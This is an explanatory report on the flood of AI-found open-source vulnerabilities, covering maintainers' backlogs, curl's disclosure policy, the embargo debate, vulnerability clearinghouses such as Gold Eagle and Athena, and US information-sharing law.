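On May 22, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to a message on Openwall. By November 2, just over 23 weeks later, it had added 3,491 reports and 532 patches, or about 149 reports and 23 patches a week. Subtracting patches from reports leaves 4,458 unpatched. If both rates continue, the number after t more weeks will be:

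4,458 + (149 − 23) × t

If the backlog keeps growing by 126 a week, it will reach about 7,700 after half a year. Even if Anthropic sent no more reports, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the present backlog at 23 a week. If they doubled their speed while reports kept coming at the same rate, the backlog would still grow by 103 a week. To stop the growth, they would have to work more than six times as fast, or Anthropic would have to send far fewer reports.

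These figures are rough because Anthropic began counting findings from more models between the two dates and later removed duplicates. Maintainers also reject some reports, which then need no patch. The 5,087 reports are spread over 680 projects, about seven or eight each. A well-staffed project could handle that many if Anthropic were the only one sending reports, but others send them too. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

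### curl's attempts to cope

According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl was receiving three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Many of the AI-written ones were worthless. Early in 2026 the project stopped paying for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send junk. Reports then improved, and a larger share proved to be real vulnerabilities than in 2024, but the number of reports also rose, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Stenberg warned in April that good reports would overload maintainers even more.

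Stenberg wrote in another weekly note that about ten reports were arriving every day during one week in October. That was a peak, about twenty times the rate a year earlier. Closing the bounty had dealt with the bad reports but left the maintainers with more good ones, which they couldn't dismiss at a glance.

Curl's maintainers can't ignore minor flaws. If they refuse a CVE number for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and another body may assign one. So since October 26 the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this part of a survival strategy. Each report takes the same work, but more people can share it. They can also look for related mistakes before a release, which matters because outsiders with AI tools now search every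 published fix for something the maintainers missed. Stenberg accepts that the policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

Smaller projects have fewer people to share the work. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that maintainers of these projects feared becoming the next target.

### From unknown flaws to known and unfixed ones

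Sistany's *After Cheap Discovery* argues that AI has changed what an unfixed flaw usually is. It used to be one that nobody had found. Increasingly it is one that somebody has found, rated and put off. Sistany proposes that companies measure this at each release:

coverage = vulnerabilities remediated ÷ vulnerabilities identified

A finding counts as identified once someone has confirmed it and removed duplicates. It counts as remediated only when the flaw is gone from the product, so a workaround isn't enough. A company could raise its coverage by searching less, so Sistany wants it to publish what it searched and how.

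Companies tend to fix the easy flaws first, so the ones left over tend to be harder to fix, and these are often mistakes of design. Suppose the hospital's booking application accepts any request from the image library's server without checking it. Correcting that would mean changing several programs at once, and the flaw is also what an intruder would most like to find. But an error in code that reads files from strangers, like the one in the image library, can be easy to fix and still valuable to attackers.

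A list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is also worth stealing, and many companies keep it in the same system as their ordinary bug reports. Delaying a repair makes it more expensive, because once the product has shipped the company must fix several versions and persuade customers to upgrade. But a team that can't fix everything has to delay some repairs. A CISA directive of June 2026 gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and lets them leave the least urgent ones until the next major upgrade of the affected system.

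Sistany's boldest claim is that better patch-writing tools can't solve the problem, because most of the cost of a repair lies in testing, adapting and releasing it. Curl's experience only partly supports this, since its maintainers spent much of their time deciding what the reports meant. Sistany acknowledges that no published breakdown of costs settles the question. Vendors also don't publish their coverage at release, so Sistany gives good reasons to measure the backlog but little evidence of its size.

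### The case against embargoes

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, long taught new colleagues that maintainers could ignore other feedback but owed security researchers who reported vulnerabilities a quick answer and public credit. In return, the researchers provided rare insight and the secrecy maintainers needed to ship a patch before attackers struck.

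In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that the reasons for this bargain no longer hold, because almost anyone can now run a model that matches most security researchers. A stranger's report is about as useful to a maintainer as a model's raw output, since the hard part is working out which findings are real. Secrecy is also less useful, because attackers can ask their own model. Valsorda had recently thought curl went too far when it closed its reporting channels for a month, but could no longer say why answering reports was the best way to protect users.

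A similar argument had begun in April on oss-security, a public mailing list. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who handles flaws for the cloud software OpenStack, was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything a language model had found, and to stop working under embargo. Stanley's projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but Stanley wrote that the projects' processes were "bursting at the seams". Tarreau (2026), replying in the same thread, was increasingly treating such flaws as already public. Torvalds took the same view in May. Another participant pointed to the developers of several widely used DNS servers, which translate web addresses.

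Secrecy also slows the repair, because under an embargo fewer people can see the report, test the patch or notice a related flaw. Bachmeyer (2026), another participant, argued that a duplicate report means the flaw is already partly public, so maintainers who receive one should consider dropping the embargo and speeding up the fix.

### The case for keeping some secrets

Valsorda's argument is weakest for flaws that only the best models can find. GPT-6 Astra found several that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and the public can't use Astra without safeguards. Valsorda concedes that not everyone has the best models but expects open ones to catch up in one to three months. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking tasks, long enough for a 90-day embargo to end before attackers catch up. Stanley's summary of the thread also includes the objection that someone with enough time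 and money can find any flaw, so a flaw isn't common knowledge just because a public model could find it. Stanley still advises colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

Valsorda also thinks attackers probably struggle to tell real findings from false ones, as defenders do. But an attacker can try each finding and needs only one that works, while a maintainer has to deal with them all.

Early publication puts users who patch slowly at the most risk. If a hospital will install the update on day 110 either way, publishing the flaw on day 0 instead of day 45 gives attackers another 45 days to exploit it. Publishing might also discourage some people from reporting flaws to maintainers. ROI AI (2026), a vendor that had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack, wrote that it would have kept quiet about one of them if it had known the project would make it public.

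How these arguments balance depends on how soon someone else finds the flaw. Suppose a patch takes 45 days to prepare in private. Others rediscover the flaw at a constant daily rate r, and the first to do so is an attacker. On average, attackers can then use the flaw before the patch comes out for this many days:

45 − (1 − exp(−45r)) / r

If the maintainers publish the flaw at once, attackers can use it every day until the patch is released. If users install the patch equally quickly either way, immediate publication protects them better only if it leads to a patch in fewer days than the right-hand column shows.

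| How often others find the flaw | Average days of exposure during a 45-day embargo |
|---|---|
| 5.7% within a year | 0.2 |
| Half within a year | 1.9 |
| Half within a month | 17 |
| Half within a week | 35 |

Even if someone else finds half of all flaws within a month, publishing has to cut the repair time from 45 days to 17 before users benefit. If half are found within a week, cutting it to 35 days is enough. The calculation overstates the harm of keeping flaws private, because many people who rediscover them are honest, and the harm of publishing them, because attackers ignore most published flaws.

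### How often do others find the same flaw?

The old evidence favours embargoes. The figure of 5.7% a year predates today's models and comes from flaws that their owners kept secret to exploit. Security economists have long recognised how important this number is. Sistany recalls that Eric Rescorla asked in 2004 whether finding flaws did any good, since removing one of a great many barely changes the risk.

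The new evidence is mostly anecdotal. Torvalds complained of enormous duplication, and Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, cited duplicate reports there as further evidence. ROI AI replied that OpenStack had not called any of ROI AI's reports a duplicate. None of them gave a duplication rate. Duplicates are also evidence mainly about easy flaws, because many people find those.

Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, at a time when the ledger listed 202 as fixed. This is better evidence, though maintainers may have fixed some of them by luck. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck's November article is wrong to treat the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as flaws that someone else found first. The 419 withdrawn entries can include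 flaws that outsiders already knew about, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, or about 0.5%, compared with around 1.4% of all flaws. This gives some support to the view that attackers are not routinely finding the same flaws with their own models. If they were, more of these flaws should have turned up in attacks, unless the attacks went unnoticed.

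The ledger could help settle the dispute because each entry carries the date Anthropic committed to it. As Anthropic reveals the details, researchers could check how many of the flaws someone else reported within 90 days, how serious those flaws were, and whether the finder used a public model. If outsiders with public models find most of the serious flaws within weeks, Valsorda is right and long embargoes mainly delay repairs. Secrecy is still justified for serious flaws if outsiders find only the minor ones. A controlled test would give cleaner evidence, with several teams searching the same code using different models and researchers counting how many flaws the teams have in common.

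Until someone does this, curl's division by severity looks like the best policy. It gives up secrecy only for flaws below high severity, where disclosure risks the least, and these make up over 90% of the reports it receives. When a high-severity flaw arrived this autumn, the project kept the details private and moved its next release forward by a few weeks, to October 14 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Valsorda makes a similar exception for extremely severe flaws and for reports from trusted sources. The main danger of curl's policy is that an attacker could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

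### Which remedies would help?

The easiest remedy is for finders to do more of the work. Torvalds asks people who use AI tools to read the documentation and write a patch as well, and GitHub now requires a working demonstration. Cornelißen's own project checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects, compared with 12% of those Anthropic reported. The project is small and its founder published the 80% figure, so the comparison isn't a fair test. Finders who must check every report will also send fewer, which helps more in the backlog calculation than moderately faster repairs.

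The patch needs testing against more than the original exploit, as the wrong patches from DARPA's contest showed. The report should also be short, since Stenberg finds AI-written reports excessively long even when the bug is simple.

Money helps if it pays for people's time. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security consists of credits for using Claude. Credits can buy more scans, but they don't pay volunteers for their time. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, wants governments to fund maintainers and to make companies spend part of their profits on the open-source libraries they use (Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*). One working model is Geomys, an organisation of professional Go maintainers that includes Valsorda. Companies that depend on its maintainers' code pay it a retainer. Funding takes time to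 help, though, because new reviewers must learn a program well enough to reject plausible but wrong patches.

Maintainers can also run the models themselves. OSS Scanner gives them free scans by Anthropic's strongest models, and Gooding (2026) notes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that the reports include proposed fixes. Scanning each change before release would bring the greatest benefit, because a flaw fixed at that stage needs no CVE number or embargo, and users such as hospitals have no update to install. Scanning old code adds to the backlog. Stenberg may withdraw curl from the service if its findings remain trivial.

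More frequent releases shorten the wait between finishing a fix and releasing it. A project that releases every eight weeks holds a finished fix for four weeks on average, and one that releases every two weeks holds it for one. If the fix is already in the public code, attackers can study it during that wait. But moving from eight weeks to two would give the hospital's supplier four times as many updates to test. Frequent releases help people whose software updates itself, and may do little for an organisation that installs updates twice a year.

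A machine-checked proof can rule out a whole class of flaw. On October 22, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Such work has historically taken experts years, and proving the core of one operating system, seL4, correct took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the proof for a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake.

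Sistany values proofs because they let a team decide once to rule out a class of flaw, instead of choosing under deadline pressure which instances to fix. In September, Sistany recommended starting with new code and doubted that proofs could be applied to most software already in use. The 123 libraries show that they can be applied to some of it. At the hospital, a proof about the image library could rule out the crash caused by the malformed picture. It would not reveal that the booking application trusts the wrong server, because a proof only checks a program against its specification, and in that case the specification itself would be wrong. A team in a hurry may also weaken the specification until the proof succeeds, so Sistany wants specification changes reviewed as carefully as code changes.

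## Who collects AI-found flaws and passes on the fixes?

In the summer of 2026, the US government and several groups of companies each set up a way to collect AI-found flaws, merge duplicate reports and get fixes to users. The government's is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. These efforts could spare maintainers some of the reports that now overwhelm them. But the efforts overlap, and none can make a private company repair its product or a hospital install an update. So far there is little public evidence of what they have achieved.

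### What has to be shared, and with whom

The hospital's technicians need to know whether a patch exists, whether attackers are already using the flaw, and what to do if they can't install the patch this week. They don't need to know exactly how the image library fails, but its maintainers do, and for a serious flaw the maintainers need those details in private. AI developers can also pass on what their new models can do and any signs that customers are using those models to attack people.

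| Information | Who needs it first | How fast | How secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the flaw works | The software's maintainers | Within days | Private until a patch exists, if the flaw is serious |
| The patch or a workaround | Everyone who runs the software | At once | Public |
| Whether attackers are using the flaw | Everyone who runs the software | Within hours | Public, without details of the victims |
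| What a new model can do | Governments and large defenders | Before release | Partly secret |
| Signs of misuse | Other AI developers, investigators and likely targets | Within hours | Private, to protect users and investigations |

A workaround blocks an attack without repairing the software. For example, the hospital could turn off photograph uploads and ask patients to bring their referral letters. That would protect the booking site the same afternoon, but the instruction would also give attackers a hint about where the flaw is.

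Security teams use the four labels of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely a message may be shared. Only the people who receive a TLP:RED message directly may see it. Recipients may pass a TLP:AMBER message to colleagues and clients who need it, and a TLP:GREEN message to others in their field, but may not publish either. TLP:CLEAR puts no limits on sharing, and CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) reserves it for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse. A report about the image library might therefore go to the maintainers as RED, an early warning might go to hospital security staff as GREEN, and the final advisory would be CLEAR. The labels don't encrypt anything, so they rely on trust, and one careless recipient can spread a message beyond its intended audience.

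CISA also has a guide to sharing information about AI security, which it planned after the 2024 exercise with AI companies. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that AI developers, suppliers and users can voluntarily share information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's partnership with industry. The guide dates from January 2025, well before maintainers were receiving thousands of AI-generated reports, so CISA probably didn't design it for that volume.

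AI developers have a separate channel for warning one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats and worrying new abilities. If one company catches a customer building malware, the others can look for the same person among their own customers. Sharing this information doesn't help once the attacker moves to an open-weight model on a private computer, where no developer can see how it is used. Anthropic has also promised US officials early access to its threat intelligence, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

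### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle's legal basis is Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which also set up the secret testing framework. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep participants from all scanning the same code, find and confirm flaws, decide which ones need fixing first, and help distribute patches. The order gives it no power to compel a patch and no new money. At launch, the White House (2026) described it as using the government's existing authorities and resources.

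The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is based in the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the defence department). Officials said models such as Mythos would search for flaws, and engineers from government and industry would rank and fix them. Officials were still building a system to share details of the flaws without leaking them.

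SC Media noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day. By September, the law firm Wiley Rein was describing it in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) as managed jointly by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. The Treasury works closely with banks, CISA already coordinates the disclosure of flaws, and the NSA, part of the Department of War, studies foreign hackers.

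Reports arrive through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which people can use anonymously. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* describes VINCE as a secure platform that CISA sponsors and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts. The institute also runs CERT/CC, a coordination centre that considers, among other things, whether a flaw could cause damage across a whole country, as one in the internet's address system might.

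Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory help CISA with this work. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) explains that they collect flaws from direct reports, public sources and CISA's own research. They check each flaw against existing CVE entries and old cases, open a case if it is new, and put the finder in touch with the vendor. Gold Eagle adds software to do some of the early sorting. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use AI to analyse and rank reports before passing them to CERT/CC for possible disclosure.

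CISA's fact sheet of August 14 calls Gold Eagle "a software capability" for taking in, checking and merging AI-related reports. The July announcement described a much more ambitious project, with teams of engineers and searches by the strongest models. The two descriptions may cover different parts of the same project, but officials have explained only the handling of reports in detail. CISA told people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE, and ExecutiveGov reports that Gold Eagle is an additional channel alongside the existing programme.

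### What has Gold Eagle delivered?

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. Public accounts since then give no figures for the reports it has received, the duplicates it has removed or the patches it has helped to deliver. In mid-August, Cybersecurity Dive found its value still unclear. Later that month, GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* still quoted experts on what Gold Eagle could do if enough companies took part.

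Gold Eagle may be working well in private, since a clearinghouse can't advertise flaws that nobody has patched. But counts of reports and patches would not reveal those flaws, and without such counts outsiders can't tell whether it has sped up any repairs. Its leadership may also be changing. In November, the White House said it was reorganising how it handles cybersecurity after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

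### The private efforts

Akrites is the closest private equivalent to Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation launched it with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and about fifteen other organisations. It has a shared team that responds to security flaws in important open-source software and a single process for disclosing them. The founding members supply engineers and money. Fixes go back into each project's official version on the maintainers' terms, so everyone can get them.

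Some open-source developers worried that Akrites would take over projects. David Wheeler replied on Openwall that it acts as "maintainer of last resort" only when a critical package has no active maintainer. Another participant there feared that Akrites would duplicate the private mailing list on which Linux distributions warn one another about flaws. Someone replied that the two work at different stages, since Akrites starts by taking in reports.

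Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, runs Athena, whose members report flaws through an encrypted portal. Chainguard merges duplicates, works out when each flaw entered the code and checks whether the newest version already fixes it. It then builds a repaired version of the software, which members can use for 30 days before the flaw becomes public.

Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* reports that Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches for 500 projects by its launch. One patch can resolve several findings, and many findings may have been duplicates, so these figures don't show what share of the flaws had been fixed. Chainguard supplied the numbers about a month before it expected to disclose the first flaws, so outsiders could not check them.

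Athena's 30 days are a small version of the head start that Glasswing offered. Members such as JPMorganChase and Cloudflare can protect themselves early, while a hospital that isn't a member has to wait. The hospital is no worse off if the flaw would have stayed secret for those 30 days anyway, but it is worse off if the public patch was ready sooner, or if someone with access to the repaired version compares it with the old one and works out the flaw.

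IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell concentrates on fixing flaws. Red Hat says it supplies verified fixes stable enough for businesses to use and returns them to the original projects. The companies committed $5 billion to it, according to a SecurityWeek headline. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who runs Luta Security, says Akrites coordinates disclosure, Athena organises findings and Lightwell sells the fix.

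The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia and Red Hat, mainly develops tools meant to protect AI systems, including open-weight models and the software that lets a model act as an agent. According to Wiley Rein, the alliance also plans to use AI to find flaws, judge whether attackers could exploit them and manage patches. A maintainer could benefit from such tools without sending the alliance a report.

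### One flaw, several routes

Suppose five people find the flaw in the hospital's image library in the same week. A bank employee reports it to Athena, a cloud company's engineer reports it to Akrites, and a security consultant submits it through VINCE, where Gold Eagle's software picks up the report. The other two write directly to the maintainers. Each of the three bodies checks its own reports for duplicates and finds none. The analysts behind VINCE also search for a CVE number, but the flaw doesn't have one yet because everyone is keeping it secret. The two volunteers who maintain the library therefore receive five reports, as many as they would have without any clearinghouse.

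That is the worst case. If each finder chose at random between the maintainers and the three bodies, the maintainers would receive about 3.5 reports on average. If the three bodies also compared reports with one another, the average would fall to about 2.2. They might be able to do this by sharing only which library and which part of its code are affected, though a spy who saw even that much would know where to look.

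On day 15, Chainguard gives Athena's members a repaired version. The maintainers publish their patch on day 45, and the news then has to reach the people who run the software. Industries often have a central body that passes on security warnings. WaterISAC is the one for water companies. Its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) reports that WaterISAC takes part in Gold Eagle and will share useful information with its members. A similar body for health care could warn the hospital.

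The warning would name the image library, but the hospital's technicians may never have heard of it. Only their supplier knows that the booking site uses it. The supplier still has to test the new version before the technicians install it on day 110. Even if Gold Eagle, Akrites and Athena all worked perfectly, they might not shorten those 65 days. If the supplier is a Lightwell customer, Lightwell might save it some testing.

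The private bodies would help more if the library's volunteers had stopped maintaining it years ago. Nobody would have answered the five reports, but Akrites could write and publish the patch itself. The private bodies would help least with a flaw in the booking application, because they concentrate on open-source software and only the supplier can change the application's code. The finder could still report it through VINCE, and CERT/CC could step in if the supplier didn't reply.

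### Can a voluntary clearinghouse work?

Moussouris argues that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicated work only among those who join. Researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers. Companies may also share less if they fear lawsuits over what they disclose. Within that limit, Moussouris expects participants to waste less computing power on the same code and government agencies to stop duplicating one another's searches. But even a few participants could make a large difference, because a few companies run very large searches. Anthropic alone has sent maintainers thousands of reports.

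Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the software security company Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle. "The private sector is doing a great job here," Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive. Corridor is a founding member of Athena, so Stamos has a stake in the private alternative. Stamos also makes an argument that doesn't depend on Athena, which is that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws before the Trump administration cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. On this view, the government should rebuild CISA instead of creating something new. Noah Ringler, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, also questions why the government didn't put more resources into the existing bodies.

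CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private and volunteer efforts and that CISA is helping to run it. Since reports go through VINCE to CERT/CC, much of the system that Stamos and Ringler want to strengthen is already part of Gold Eagle. The private bodies also lack the government's intelligence about foreign hackers, and their members have no duty to the hospital. Those are good reasons for a government role, but they don't explain why the government needed a new name and a new lead department.

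Staffing is a more serious weakness. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Suppose 150 reports arrive each week and the analysts can finish 100. After 12 weeks, 600 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait six weeks. If a third of the reports are duplicates, better sorting could let the analysts keep up, but it would help less if most reports are real and distinct.

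The executive order told the government's personnel office to expand a program for hiring cybersecurity specialists. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), from a Washington research institute that supports Gold Eagle, also recommends bringing in experts from private companies. Until new people arrive, taking in more flaw reports could only move the backlog from the maintainers to CERT/CC. Maintainers might welcome that, but users would still be waiting for a patch.

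Moussouris also worries about what organisations do after receiving a report. In July, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK published a guide to running a disclosure programme. Moussouris criticised it for leaving out the international standard on investigating and repairing reported flaws. Moussouris has a professional interest here, having co-written that standard and advising companies on such work, but a hospital supplier that sets up an email address for reports also needs someone to answer them.

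The Treasury's role puzzles many experts. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which gives the department a reason to be involved. But the Treasury doesn't usually track down the owners of flawed software and persuade them to fix it, and Moussouris points out that researchers and maintainers have built decades of trust with CERT/CC. The arrangement could work if CERT/CC handles the reports and the Treasury mainly brings in the banks. It could fail if Treasury officials decide which flaws matter most, because they know much less about water pumps and hospital records than about payments.

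### A target for thieves

Anyone who broke into VINCE could find details of many unpatched flaws. Moussouris calls this a "bug jackpot" and asks why a thief would attack a thousand separate companies instead. Recent incidents make the worry reasonable. Moussouris notes that keys to CISA's cloud systems sat in a public code repository for six months. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* that the bureau took the systems down in November and had not disclosed what the attackers might have seen. That hack has no known connection to Gold Eagle.

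FDD shares the concern but treats it as a reason to build the system carefully. It recommends strict limits on access, constant monitoring and a system that checks every request, even those from inside the network. Not building Gold Eagle wouldn't remove the danger, because Athena, Anthropic and other private organisations hold similar collections.

Faster repair also makes a collection of flaws less valuable to attackers. If 150 serious flaws arrive each week and each takes 90 days to patch, the collection holds about 1,900 unpatched flaws at any time. If each takes 14 days, it holds 300. When a clearinghouse gathers reports faster than people can repair the flaws, its collection keeps growing and it becomes a more attractive target.

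### A hospital, a bank and the same flaw

Gold Eagle is supposed to rank flaws, but Moussouris argues that no central body can produce one list that is right for a hospital, a bank and a government agency. Organisations have good reasons to patch in different orders. A bank may have a spare copy of its website and be able to update it at noon on a Monday. A hospital may have only one booking system, and a failed update could leave patients without appointments.

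The best public guide to how the government ranks flaws is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, the June order that gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous ones. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets deadlines using four questions:

- Can people reach the machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
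- Does a successful attacker gain partial or total control of the machine?

Moussouris considers at least two of these criteria subjective and specific to each organisation. That seems too strong, because CISA publishes its own answers to the last three for every CVE number. An agency answers only the first itself, so each flaw has at most two possible sets of answers. But this consistency supports Moussouris's wider point. If the hospital's booking site and a bank's website are both on the public internet, they get the same deadline for the flaw in the image library, even though an attack or a failed update would have very different consequences for each.

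The directive avoids some of this problem because it binds only federal civilian agencies. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director encouraging others to do something similar. The rules also reach some private companies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, said it would require matching rules by December 7, 2026. If the hospital's supplier also sells an approved cloud service to the government, it may have to patch that service faster, and other customers using the same version could benefit.

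In certain cases, the directive requires agencies to check whether an attacker got in before they installed the patch (CISA, 2026). This check would be useful to any hospital, because a patch closes the original way in but doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

### Warnings people can act on

The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were most hopeful about the simpler service of telling people that a patch exists and why they should install it now. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it is "a really important role for the government". He was less worried about checking reports, because people have become better at separating real flaws from nonsense. Curl's experience only partly supports this, because its maintainers still had to spend days working out how serious the real problems were.

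The government can add information that a maintainer doesn't have. It may know that a criminal group has started attacking hospitals, or that a foreign intelligence service is interested in water companies. With that information, a flaw that looks minor to the volunteers who maintain a software library could turn out to be urgent for a particular industry. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that such information would be especially valuable to local governments and other small operators that can't investigate flaws themselves.

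A warning can also help before a patch exists. In March, the security company Mandiant reported that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Until the patch arrives, the only useful advice is a workaround, such as turning off the hospital's photograph uploads. Operators of old industrial equipment may need workarounds for much longer, because the manufacturer may never release a patch.

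CISA has published its catalogue of exploited flaws for years, yet organisations still don't fully patch most of them. Gold Eagle will achieve little if it sends more notices to people who already get too many. Telling a hospital which of its products contains the flaw, what attackers are doing with it and what to change today would be much more useful than sending another severity score.

Lorenc's own company, Chainguard, thinks a finished fix is better than even a good warning. Its *Summer of Clearinghouses* argues that customers need the fix in the place where they already get their software, and reports that most of Chainguard's fixes arrive within about two days of an advisory. It calls Athena the least important thing the company has built. Chainguard sells such fixes, so it has a reason to prefer them to free warnings. It is probably right about companies whose software can update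 automatically. But the hospital would still have to test the fix with its booking system, and a clear warning could persuade the technicians to do that in a week instead of a month.

### How to tell whether it works

Moussouris recommends measuring three things before and after a clearinghouse starts: the share of flaws that people fix, how long the fixes take, and how often the same flaws return. SecurityWeek reports that the Linux Foundation will hold Akrites to a harder test, judging success by whether users install patches rather than whether maintainers publish them. By that test, the fix for the hospital's flaw counts as a success only on day 110.

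A simple before-and-after comparison could still mislead, because AI is changing the speed of repair everywhere. Suppose the median time to patch a flaw falls from 60 days to 40 among flaws that go through Gold Eagle, and from 60 to 45 among similar flaws that people report directly. Gold Eagle then accounts for at most five of the 20 days. The two groups of flaws also have to be similar in severity. Vendors usually hurry to fix the most dangerous flaws, so a clearinghouse that handles only those would have short patch times even if it did nothing to speed up repair.

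Gold Eagle started without publishing a baseline, but researchers could reconstruct part of one from CVE records and vendors' advisories. They would need the clearinghouse to publish monthly counts of reports received, duplicates removed, flaws confirmed and patches released, and how long each step took. The clearinghouse could also ask hospitals, banks and water companies when they installed the patches for a sample of those flaws.

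## What do law, trust and national borders allow to be shared?

US law protects companies that share details of an unpatched flaw with one another or with the government, but that protection was due to expire on December 11, 2026. China requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days. The EU requires reports within 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already using. Companies also have to trust whoever receives a report, but some of the governments asking for reports break into computers themselves. The hardest case so far came in December 2026, when US officials revealed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption in use today, without saying which.

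### What the 2015 Act protects

The main US law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency with the same initials, CISA. It covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share for a security purpose. Companies can't be held liable for sharing them in the way the Act sets out, and competitors can exchange them without breaking antitrust law. The government must keep what it receives out of freedom of information releases, and regulators can't use it to punish the company that sent it.

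The Act's definition of an indicator includes information needed to describe a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one, even if no attack has occurred. The flaw in the hospital's image library would therefore qualify on the day the researcher found it, and the malformed picture that proves it probably would too. A workaround or patch would probably qualify as a defensive measure.

The protection covers only the act of sharing, so patients whose records leak through a flaw can still sue the supplier for not fixing it. A company that has promised a customer secrecy by contract is still bound by that promise. For reports to the federal government, the protection from lawsuits generally applies only if they go through a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. The Act is older than both VINCE and Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse based in the Treasury. *AI-Driven Vulnerability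 Sharing* advises companies that are unsure whether the Act covers their part in Gold Eagle to ask a lawyer and look for protection in the terms of participation.

Some of what AI developers know doesn't fit the law's definitions well. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. But he wants Congress to add things like distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. A developer's private estimate of what its next model can do seems to fit the definition of a "threat indicator" even less well.

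Suppose the supplier wants to send other companies a log of an attack on the booking site, and the log contains patients' internet addresses. Under the Act, the supplier can share the log after removing personal details that it knows are unrelated to the attack. Without the Act, a patient could sue over the disclosure, and the supplier would have to pay lawyers even if it won. Two rival suppliers that agreed to keep a flaw quiet until both had patched it might face a claim of collusion. Other laws and contracts would still protect some of this sharing, so the supplier mostly risks expense and uncertainty, but that may be enough for its lawyers to advise against sharing.

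### A law that lives on short renewals

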